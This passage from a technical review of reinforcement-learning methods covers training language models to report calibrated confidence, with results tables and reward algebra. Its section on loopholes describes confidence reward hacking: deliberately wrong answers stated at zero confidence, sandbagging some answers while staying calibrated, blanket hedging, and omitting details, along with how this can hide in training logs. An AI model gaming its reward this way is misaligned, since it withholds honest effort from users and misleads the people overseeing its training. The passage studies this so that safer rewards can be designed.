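Both parts of their theorem follow from this expression. Whatever answer the model gives, it earns the most on average by stating *q* = *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². This rises with *p*, so the best choice is the answer most likely to be right. If Punta Gorda has a 60% chance of being right and Belmopan 30%, a model that states those probabilities earns an average of 0.36 for Punta Gorda and 0.09 for Belmopan. Stating Punta Gorda at 0.9 lowers its average reward to 0.27. The proof does not extend to every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence can earn more than an honest attempt.

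The same reward can be derived from thresholds. Suppose an outside rule withholds every answer with a stated confidence below *t*, and the model gets 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one. These are the payoffs that Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by 1 − *t*. Added up over all thresholds from 0 to 1, they come to *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. He, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that doubling these amounts gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, weighted equally.

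### What RLCR achieved

The theorem describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, but training may not reach it. Damani and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs for a third of the training questions and both for another third, so the model had little chance of answering many of them. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems.

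Their main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An ECE of 0 is perfect. For comparison, they trained the same model for correctness alone and got its confidence in two ways, by asking the model and by training a second 7B model to predict whether each answer was right. The table also gives AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance level. Results for unfamiliar tasks are averages over six other question sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

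| Trained on | Method | ECE, familiar task | AUROC, familiar task | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness, plus second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Correctness, plus second model | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
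| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Models trained with RLCR were slightly less accurate than models trained for correctness alone, scoring 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% against 72.9% on mathematics.

RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is limited evidence that it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because a model that stated 62% for every answer, and was right 62% of the time, would have an ECE of 0. That model's Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. RLCR's confidence did vary between questions, and its accuracy was higher when its confidence was higher. But much of the improvement came from lowering overall confidence from near-certainty to about the right level, and less came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

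On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR roughly halved the calibration error, but a typical gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. MIT News (2026), in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, reported that the method cut calibration error by up to 90%, which matches the result on HotpotQA but not those on new tasks. The averages also include some scores that are good by coincidence. Every method got about 90% right on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The model trained for correctness alone looked well calibrated there because it gave 85–100% confidence on every set of questions, including those where it did badly.

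The second model is a strong alternative to RLCR. On mathematics, it was as well calibrated as RLCR and clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's advantage was largest on unfamiliar tasks after HotpotQA training, where its AUROC was 0.68 against the second model's 0.58. After mathematics training, a version of the second model trained directly on the Brier score came close to RLCR on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 0.27 against RLCR's 0.25. RLCR takes less compute to run because it needs only one model.

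Most of the benefit came from the reward, and the written analysis added some more. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its replies shrank by more than half. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

To improve the analyses, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, before RLCR training on mathematics. This copy had the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy on them was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer part. Adding a warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the lost accuracy came from a formatting habit learned during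 training on mathematics.

The method's benefits vary between models. RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, an open model from a different developer, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B. A later study by He and colleagues used RLCR as a comparison for their own method, training two other Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of mathematics and HotpotQA. They scored each model by its average payoff over ten thresholds, so withholding every answer would earn 0. On AIME 2024, the 30B model scored −0.169 after training for correctness alone and 0.096 after RLCR. On a checked version of SimpleQA, where it got only about 9% right, it scored −0.31 after either kind of training. RLCR did improve the SimpleQA score for the 4B model, so this is not a general limit, but a reward that teaches a model when its mathematics is unreliable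 does not necessarily teach it which facts it lacks.

### Rewarding Doubt: betting on an answer

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained only the confidence, whereas RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together. They describe the task as a betting game, in which high confidence is a large bet that wins a lot if the answer is right and loses a lot if it is wrong. The model first writes an answer, which then stays fixed. It then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training rewards only the choice of that number. Accuracy should therefore stay about the same, and the model can't increase its reward by choosing a worse answer.

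The reward applies the logarithmic rule to the stated number divided by ten. A wrong answer at 10 would have an infinite penalty, so the program treats 10 as 0.999 and 0 as 0.001, which limits the penalty to about 6.9. The penalty for a wrong answer still rises steeply from 2.3 at 9 to 6.9 at 10, while the penalty for a right answer falls only from 0.105 to 0.001. A bet of 10 therefore has a higher average reward than a bet of 9 only if the answer has at least a 97.8% chance of being right.

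Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared it with other ways of getting a confidence estimate:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement between ten answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The probe is a small network that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer is right. It matched Rewarding Doubt on calibration but was somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 63.1% both before and after Rewarding Doubt training, which was designed to leave it unchanged. The probe's success also helps explain why the training works. The model already held information about its own reliability, and the reward taught it to express that information as a number.

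The training transferred unevenly to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, well below the probe's 0.210. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.543 to 0.639. The results also varied between models. ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe had the lower ECE in all four additional models that the researchers tried, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters.

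Damani and colleagues also tried training confidence separately from answers. They took their model trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% on HotpotQA, but ECE was 0.08 and AUROC 0.53, both worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.69. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. Their version used a different scoring rule and starting model from Rewarding Doubt, so the comparison doesn't settle which design is better.

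### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in that answer all the same. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, had the model state two numbers, one for its answer (*q*) and one for its reasoning (*r*). The reward is the same as in RLCR, minus an extra penalty:

right: 0.4(*q* − *r*)²

wrong: 0.15*r*²

After a right answer, the model loses reward if its stated confidence in the answer is much higher or lower than its stated confidence in the reasoning. After a wrong answer, it loses reward for stating confidence in the reasoning. The training program never checks the reasoning.

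The extra penalty makes the rule slightly improper. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the reward is highest when the model states about 47% for the answer and 34% for the reasoning. A small push towards caution may be useful, since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, but encouraging caution is a different goal from getting the model to state the true probability.

Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions. Their method had an ECE of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, and an accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 46.0%. AUROC was 0.54 for both, barely above chance. With Qwen3-8B, their method had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.17 against 0.22) and a higher AUROC (0.69 against 0.66). For Qwen2.5-7B, the second number mainly reduced overconfidence and did little to improve how well the model's confidence separated right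 answers from wrong ones.

One of their control experiments supports this reading. They randomly shuffled the older model's confidences among the questions, so that the confidences no longer had any connection to the answers. ECE on unfamiliar tasks rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below the 0.20 that RLCR got with its confidences unshuffled. A model can therefore get a fairly low ECE just by using a sensible mix of confidences.

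### Several answers with probabilities

A single number describes how much doubt there is, but not what the alternatives are. Damani and colleagues also found that a model trained with RLCR can assign high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. On unfamiliar tasks, its confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 1, although at most one answer could be right.

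Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several answers in one reply, each with a confidence, an approach they call distributional reasoning. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score across the list. In one example, a patient is underweight, has a fever and is coughing blood, and the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. If tuberculosis were the only right answer, the Brier scores would be 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, which average 0.18, so the reward would be 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

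They trained Qwen3-8B on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be reasonable, and asked for three diagnoses per case. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 from three separate replies by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. They also took 510 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 1,378. Confidence in the first diagnosis was well calibrated in both models, with ECEs of 0.01 and 0.02. But the first diagnosis was correct in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities to rule out might accept that loss, but someone who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off.

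The method did worse on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, where the ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 1. The three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, so the confidences should usually have added up to much less, with the remainder standing for "none of these". The reward penalized this tendency, but the model never tried enough alternatives during training to unlearn it.

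### From a number to a decision and a tone

With RLCR or Rewarding Doubt, even if the model's stated confidence is well calibrated, an outside rule must still decide whether to answer by comparing that number with a threshold. The rule can be only as precise as the numbers the model states. He and colleagues found that their RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, even though the prompt allowed more decimal places, so any cut-off between 0.8 and 0.9 would have the same effect as one at 0.9.

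He and colleagues also tried stating the threshold in the question, which had failed for Wu and colleagues. They traced the failure to a step in GRPO, the training method. GRPO divides the rewards in each group of replies by how widely they vary. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", this division cancels the size of the penalty, so training discourages a wrong answer equally strongly at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9. They removed the division, as Damani and colleagues had done for RLCR, and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties did not dominate training.

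As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4B model went from withholding about 19% of its answers to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still short of the 90% that the highest threshold requires. When the researchers put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold, which is good evidence for their explanation. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, also trained models to decide for themselves whether to answer, using a different training objective and instructions that ranged from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On mathematics, their models solved more problems with fewer errors than RLCR models with an outside threshold.

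These methods produce a percentage or a decision to withhold, but they don't determine how sure the wording should sound. Someone still has to choose the words that convey a probability such as 0.6 to a reader. The scoring rule applies to the number, so it doesn't reward the model for matching its wording to that number. In the HotpotQA experiments, the program that marked RLCR's answers required an exact match with the answer key, so a model that wrote "probably" in the answer part would have lost the reward for a right answer.

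## Loopholes in confidence rewards

A confidence reward can rise while the model becomes less useful. The simplest case is a reward based only on the Brier score. A model asked for the capital of Toledo District could answer "banana" and state a confidence of 0. Because the answer is wrong, the Brier penalty is 0, the lowest possible. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 0.6, has an average penalty of 0.24. Any honest attempt has some penalty on average unless its outcome is certain, so a model trained this way does best by deliberately answering every question wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

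Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Rewarding Doubt avoids it by fixing the answer first, and RLCR avoids it by adding a reward for correctness. Tan and colleagues worked out which other rewards are safe and tested how unsafe ones affect training.

### A test for safe rewards

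Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues set three conditions:

- Interpretability: as confidence rises, *f* rises and *g* falls.
- Proper scoring: if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states *c* = *p*.
- Best effort: the average reward for an honest, calibrated answer rises with *p*, so a better answer always earns more.

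They prove that any scheme with proper scoring is also interpretable, which leaves best effort as the condition to check. The average reward for a calibrated answer is *pf*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*p*). Under proper scoring, a tiny change in stated confidence around the true value makes no difference to the average, so the slope of this expression is simply:

*f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*)

Best effort therefore requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Since *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls, the gap between them is narrowest at zero confidence. So under the theorem, a proper scoring scheme is safe if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence close to zero.

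The Brier score alone fails, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. RLCR's reward gives 0 for both, so it passes with nothing to spare. A developer with a badly overconfident model might be tempted to double the Brier penalty, but then a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1 and the scheme fails. A calibrated answer now earns on average:

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*p*² − *p*

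This average is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5, while giving up at zero confidence earns 0. Under the single penalty, the average is *p*², which is never negative. The table adds a scheme that combines a reward of 1 for correctness with the logarithmic penalty. Giving up earns 0 or almost 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness, single Brier | Correctness, doubled Brier | Correctness, logarithmic |
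|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the logarithmic scheme, giving up pays until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

Calibration measures can't detect this behaviour. A model with a 60% chance of being right could deliberately spoil one answer in three, which lowers its chance to 40%, and it would still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 40% confidence.

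Tan and colleagues also connect their theorem to the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. If a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t* at each threshold *t*, RLCR's reward weights all thresholds equally. Any other set of non-negative weights also gives a safe scheme. Every safe scheme is such a weighted sum plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, with the amount for right answers at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

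### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA in which they removed two paragraphs from each question. They removed two irrelevant paragraphs from easy questions, one relevant and one irrelevant paragraph from medium questions, and two relevant paragraphs from hard questions, so the model had to answer those from memory.

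When the reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic rule alone, the model got at most 0.03% of its answers right at any difficulty in any of the four sets. Adding a reward for correctness gave these percentages of right answers on the modified HotpotQA:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness, single Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
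| Correctness, doubled Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness, logarithmic | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The doubled penalty reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions, nearly half on medium ones and more than half on hard ones. This fits the algebra, because the chance of being right falls below 50% more often on harder questions. In the final step of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

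With the same doubled penalty, accuracy collapsed to 0.02% on DeepMath-103K but was 67.1% on BigMath, almost the same as the 67.4% from training for correctness only. Even on hard BigMath problems, where the model was right about a third of the time and giving up would often have earned more reward, it kept trying. The theorem shows which behaviour earns more reward, but training may not produce it. One possible reason is that a model may seldom give up on its own, so the reward has little to strengthen. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking appears.

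A trainer could easily miss it. These are the overall results on the modified HotpotQA:

| | Right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Correctness, single Brier | 41.7% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Correctness, doubled Brier | 28.6% | 0.04 | 0.89 |

In the logs of the doubled-penalty run, accuracy would look stable and calibration far better than at the start, and better than in the safe run. AUROC benefits because a model can easily mark an answer as wrong when it has given up on it. The problem is visible in the breakdown by difficulty, where accuracy rose from 44% to 53% on easy questions during training but fell from 27% to 23% on medium questions and from 12% to 10% on hard ones. A comparison with a run trained for correctness only, which reached 42.0% overall, would also reveal it, as would a count of replies with a confidence of 0.

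A smaller penalty can close the loophole. Tan and colleagues scaled the logarithmic penalty down to about a fifth and set the lowest confidence the model could state at about 0.5%. The scheme is safe within that range. Accuracy on the modified HotpotQA was 62.7% on easy questions, 42.0% on medium and 20.9% on hard.

Schemes that passed the test did not always protect accuracy. One of them, the Brier-log hybrid, gives a reward of *c*, the model's confidence, for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained with it got 33.1% right, compared with 53.1% after training for correctness only. Overall accuracy still rose from 16% to 26% during training, so anyone reading the logs would have seen progress.

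The shape of this reward may be part of the reason. Improving an answer's chance of being right from 20% to 40% adds 0.12 to the average reward under the single Brier penalty but only 0.07 under the hybrid. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 3.6 under the hybrid and about 1 under the single penalty. A model that starts out overconfident therefore gets large penalties early in training and little reward for improving on difficult problems.

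### Schemes that lean towards boldness or caution

Safe schemes differ in how they treat errors in stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% or 50% under RLCR's reward earns 0.04 less on average than stating 70% would. Other safe schemes penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Tan and colleagues ordered them from overconfident to underconfident, and the table follows that order. Its last column gives the gap between average confidence and accuracy on BigMath after training, in percentage points.

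| Scheme | Loss for stating 90% | Loss for stating 50% | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +32 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +4 |
| Single Brier (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +1 |

All four schemes use the same threshold payoffs as before, but the two Overconfidence schemes put more weight on low thresholds, while Underconfidence-4 and the hybrid put more weight on high ones. The size of the losses matters as well as their balance. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalizes any error in confidence, so the model trained on it stayed overconfident.

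The differences past the middle of the range are small and not always in the expected direction. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, was overconfident by 38 points on the modified HotpotQA after training for correctness only and by 15 with the single Brier penalty, but by 18 with the hybrid. Choosing a cautious scheme is therefore a weak way to make a model cautious, and on DeepMath it greatly reduced accuracy.

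### How to mark "not enough information"

On the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, "not enough information" is a fair description of the text the model is given. But the answer key contains a name or a date, so the program marks this reply wrong. Under RLCR's reward, the reply scores -1 if the model states it with full confidence and 0 if it states it at 0%, the same as gibberish at 0%. A guess with a 2% chance of being right, stated at 2%, scores 0.0004 on average, so the reward gives the model almost no reason to prefer either the guess or "not enough information" at 0%.

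Tan and colleagues leave open whether to encourage the model to reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or to speculate with a confidence near 0% and point out what is missing. The first option needs an answer key that accepts the reply, so someone has to decide in advance which questions the model can't answer. That is hard, because the model trained for correctness got 21% of these hard questions right from memory. The second option works with an ordinary answer key but gives the reader a guess of little value. Schulman's scheme avoids part of the problem by giving uninformative replies their own reward, which a scheme with only *f* and *g* can't do.

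A developer may also want a model to give up below some level of confidence. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a level *t* and subtracting *f*(*t*) from the reward for right answers and *g*(*t*) from the reward for wrong ones. With RLCR's reward, a calibrated answer then earns (*p* − *t*)² on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns *t*². Giving up therefore earns more on average until *p* reaches 2*t*, so a developer who wants a cut-off of 0.6 must set *t* to 0.3.

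### Hedging everything or leaving things out

If a judge scores a long text by counting only its false statements, a model can also raise its reward without learning anything, by hedging everything it writes. For example, "the awning might be red or orange" is harder to fault than "the awning is red."

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes two defences against this in training a model to write long descriptions of images. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compares each description with a reference description and checks every difference against the image. Its instructions tell it to count a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite statement. A separate penalty then multiplies the reward *R* by a factor that shrinks with the number of hedges:

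*R* × exp(−*k* × max(0, *n* − *n*₀))

Here *n* is the number of hedges such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B", *n*₀ is the number allowed without penalty, which depends on the length of the description, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. If *k* were 0.1, for example, five hedges over *n*₀ would cut the reward by 39%.

The judge can distinguish a needless hedge from a justified one, but it has to get each case right. The formula only counts phrases from a list, so it limits the number of hedges but can't ensure that they appear in the doubtful statements. A description of a blurred photograph may need more hedges than the formula allows. A model could also learn vague wording that isn't on the list.

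Leaving out doubtful details is a related loophole. When the judge gave each description a single overall score, the reward rose quickly and the descriptions became much shorter, with fewer false statements but more omitted facts. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference description. On a separate captioning test, the model trained with that judge saw its score for counting objects fall from 44.1 to 31.1. The ClaimDiff-RL reward that compared the model's errors with those in the reference raised the score to 49.8.

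Even a reward based on individual differences has a loophole, because a short or vague description may give the judge nothing to compare and would then earn full marks for having no errors. ClaimDiff-RL gives such cases a neutral reward instead. If the training logs show reward rising while length falls, the model may be leaving things out. To detect blanket hedging, a trainer would need to track hedges per hundred words and compare how often hedged and unhedged statements are right. If both are right equally often, the hedges carry no information.

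### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

A safe reward can still produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts it. One cause is GRPO's division of rewards by how widely they vary within a group, a step that He and colleagues removed. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division pushes stated probabilities towards the extremes.

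Suppose, for example, that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9, scored with the logarithmic rule. If the event happens, 0.9 earns 0.25 more than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.9 earns 1.10 less. On average, 0.9 earns 0.15 less, so training should favour 0.7. After the division, however, the better prediction in each group gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the difference between their rewards, so the heavy penalty for being badly wrong is lost. The prediction of 0.9 is better 70% of the time, so its average is +0.4 and training favours it.

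Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions with known probabilities. With standard GRPO, a minimal model learned to state the lowest available probability for everything below 50% and the highest for everything above. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real biology experiments, namely whether reducing the activity of one gene would have a strong effect on a given pattern of activity in a cell:

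| Training algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Removing the division fixed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score has the same bias, but they trained models only with the logarithmic rule. Tan and colleagues left that step out of their experiments, so the division can't explain the hacking they found.

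Accuracy does not reveal this fault, because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. A trainer would see the stated probabilities pile up near 1% and 99%. Another sign is a drop in the reward on held-out questions, measured before the division. In the biology experiment, this reward began to drop early in the GRPO run, even though the training was meant to increase it.

### Separating the answer from the confidence

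Joint training can also reduce accuracy even when the model doesn't give wrong answers deliberately. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) consider an overconfident model that tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. They prove that the training step that best improves its accuracy points partly against the step that best improves its calibration. This is because making right answers more likely raises the model's average confidence, which needs to fall.

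This doesn't contradict RLCR's theorem, which is about the best possible final behaviour, while Ma and colleagues describe how training moves towards it. Their calculation also assumes that the model's accuracy stays fixed while its confidence is adjusted to match. In practice, an overconfident model that becomes more accurate also narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof suggests.

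Their remedy, DCPO, rewards the two parts of a reply separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence as a number. The correctness reward changes only how the model produces the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward changes only how it produces the number. This also blocks confidence reward hacking, because a deliberately wrong answer no longer earns any reward for the answer part. Unlike Rewarding Doubt, DCPO also improves the answers during the same training run.

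Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of competition and textbook problems:

| Training | Right, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2024 | Right, all five sets | ECE, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 40.0% | 0.515 | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 60.8% | 0.128 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so RLCR's loss of seven points there is weak evidence against it. RLCR was more accurate than correctness-only training on three of the five sets, and Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues mostly found small losses with the same reward. DCPO provides stronger evidence for separating the two rewards. When Ma and colleagues merged them again, accuracy over the five sets fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

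In the logs of ordinary training for correctness, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less between answers. With RLCR, the training steps varied sharply in size and the stated confidences bunched at the extremes. The division in standard GRPO can cause the same bunching, so a trainer who sees it should check the algorithm before blaming a conflict between the two goals.

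DCPO's confidence reward can also favor overconfidence. It penalizes the distance between the stated confidence and a target that blends the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with the share of right replies in its group. Suppose 60% of the replies to a question are right, the two parts have equal weight, and the model can't distinguish right replies from wrong ones. The target is then 0.8 for right replies and 0.3 for wrong ones. Since most replies are right, the model minimizes its average distance from the target by always stating 0.8, although its chance of being right is 0.6. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, would remove this bias.

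## Correcting reward models that prefer confident answers

RLCR, DCPO and similar schemes need an answer key. Without one, the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. These models tend to score confident wording above hedged wording, and their scores may not reflect whether an answer is right.

### Why human choices favour a firm tone

In the pairwise formula used to train reward models, the best gap between two answers' scores depends only on the share of raters who prefer each answer, not on their reasons. If a share *s* of raters prefer one answer, that gap is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). Anything that makes raters more likely to prefer an answer, including a firm tone, therefore raises its score.

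Suppose raters can't easily check facts, so they choose a right answer over a wrong one 65% of the time when both have the same tone. The right answer then scores 0.62 higher. Suppose they also choose a firm answer over a tentative one 70% of the time when both are equally correct, so the firm answer scores 0.85 higher. If the two effects simply add, a firm wrong answer scores 0.23 higher than a tentative right one, the reverse of Schulman's ranking.

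The formula doesn't fix a score for "I don't know" either. In the earlier schemes this reply earned 0, and the designer chose the penalty for a wrong answer. In the pairwise formula only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would fit the raters' choices equally well. The gap between "I don't know" and another reply depends on how often raters pick one over the other.

For example, raters might choose a right answer over "I don't know" 95% of the time, but choose "I don't know" over a wrong answer only 60% of the time, because they miss many errors. The reward gaps are then 2.94 and 0.41. A guess gets a higher average reward than "I don't know" once its chance of being right exceeds 0.41/(0.41 + 2.94), or about 12%. If raters slightly preferred the wrong answer to "I don't know", even a guess with no chance of being right would get a higher reward. To raise the threshold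 to 75%, the gap between "I don't know" and a wrong answer would have to be three times the gap between a right answer and "I don't know". Raters would then have to reject the wrong answer in all but about one in 6,900 comparisons, which is unrealistic for people who can't check the facts.

### How strongly reward models favour confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias with RewardBench, a collection of questions that each have a better and a worse answer. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers, using random numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They compared versions of the same answer that differed only in this line. In another test, they gave the better answer low confidence and the worse one high confidence.

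| Reward model | Prefers the better answer, no confidence stated | Prefers high confidence on the better answer | Prefers high confidence on the worse answer | Prefers the worse answer when only it has high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

A good reward model should prefer high confidence on the better answer, so the fault shows in the last two columns. ArmoRM chose the worse answer 8% of the time when neither answer had a confidence line, but 59% of the time when a confidence score was in its favour. Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, can also score answers, and its bias was much weaker.

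Newer reward models have a similar bias against hedged wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

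### Raters and automated judges

The bias probably starts with the raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human preference data that developers use for RLHF and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Raters also find errors harder to spot in assertive text. According to a summary in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Hosking and colleagues (2024) found this both when they varied how assertive the text was and when they measured its existing assertiveness.

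Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and most of these judges mark down hedges too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER, in which a judge receives a question, a reference answer and a reply to mark. When GPT-4's correct replies contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", the share that Llama 3 8B marked correct fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. The share that GPT-4o marked correct fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. The drop for Llama 3 70B was only 3 points, and GPT-4-turbo marked slightly more replies correct. Phrases of certainty, such as "I am confident that", also lowered some judges' marks, though by much less, so replies usually scored best with neither kind of phrase.

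Hedging barely affected human judges given the same task. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain replies and 87.0% on hedged ones, although only nine people took part. Unlike ordinary RLHF raters, they had a reference answer and judged correctness rather than choosing the reply they liked better. Both differences may matter, so giving raters a way to check answers and asking about correctness separately from style might reduce the bias before it reaches the reward model.

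### How much overconfidence comes from post-training

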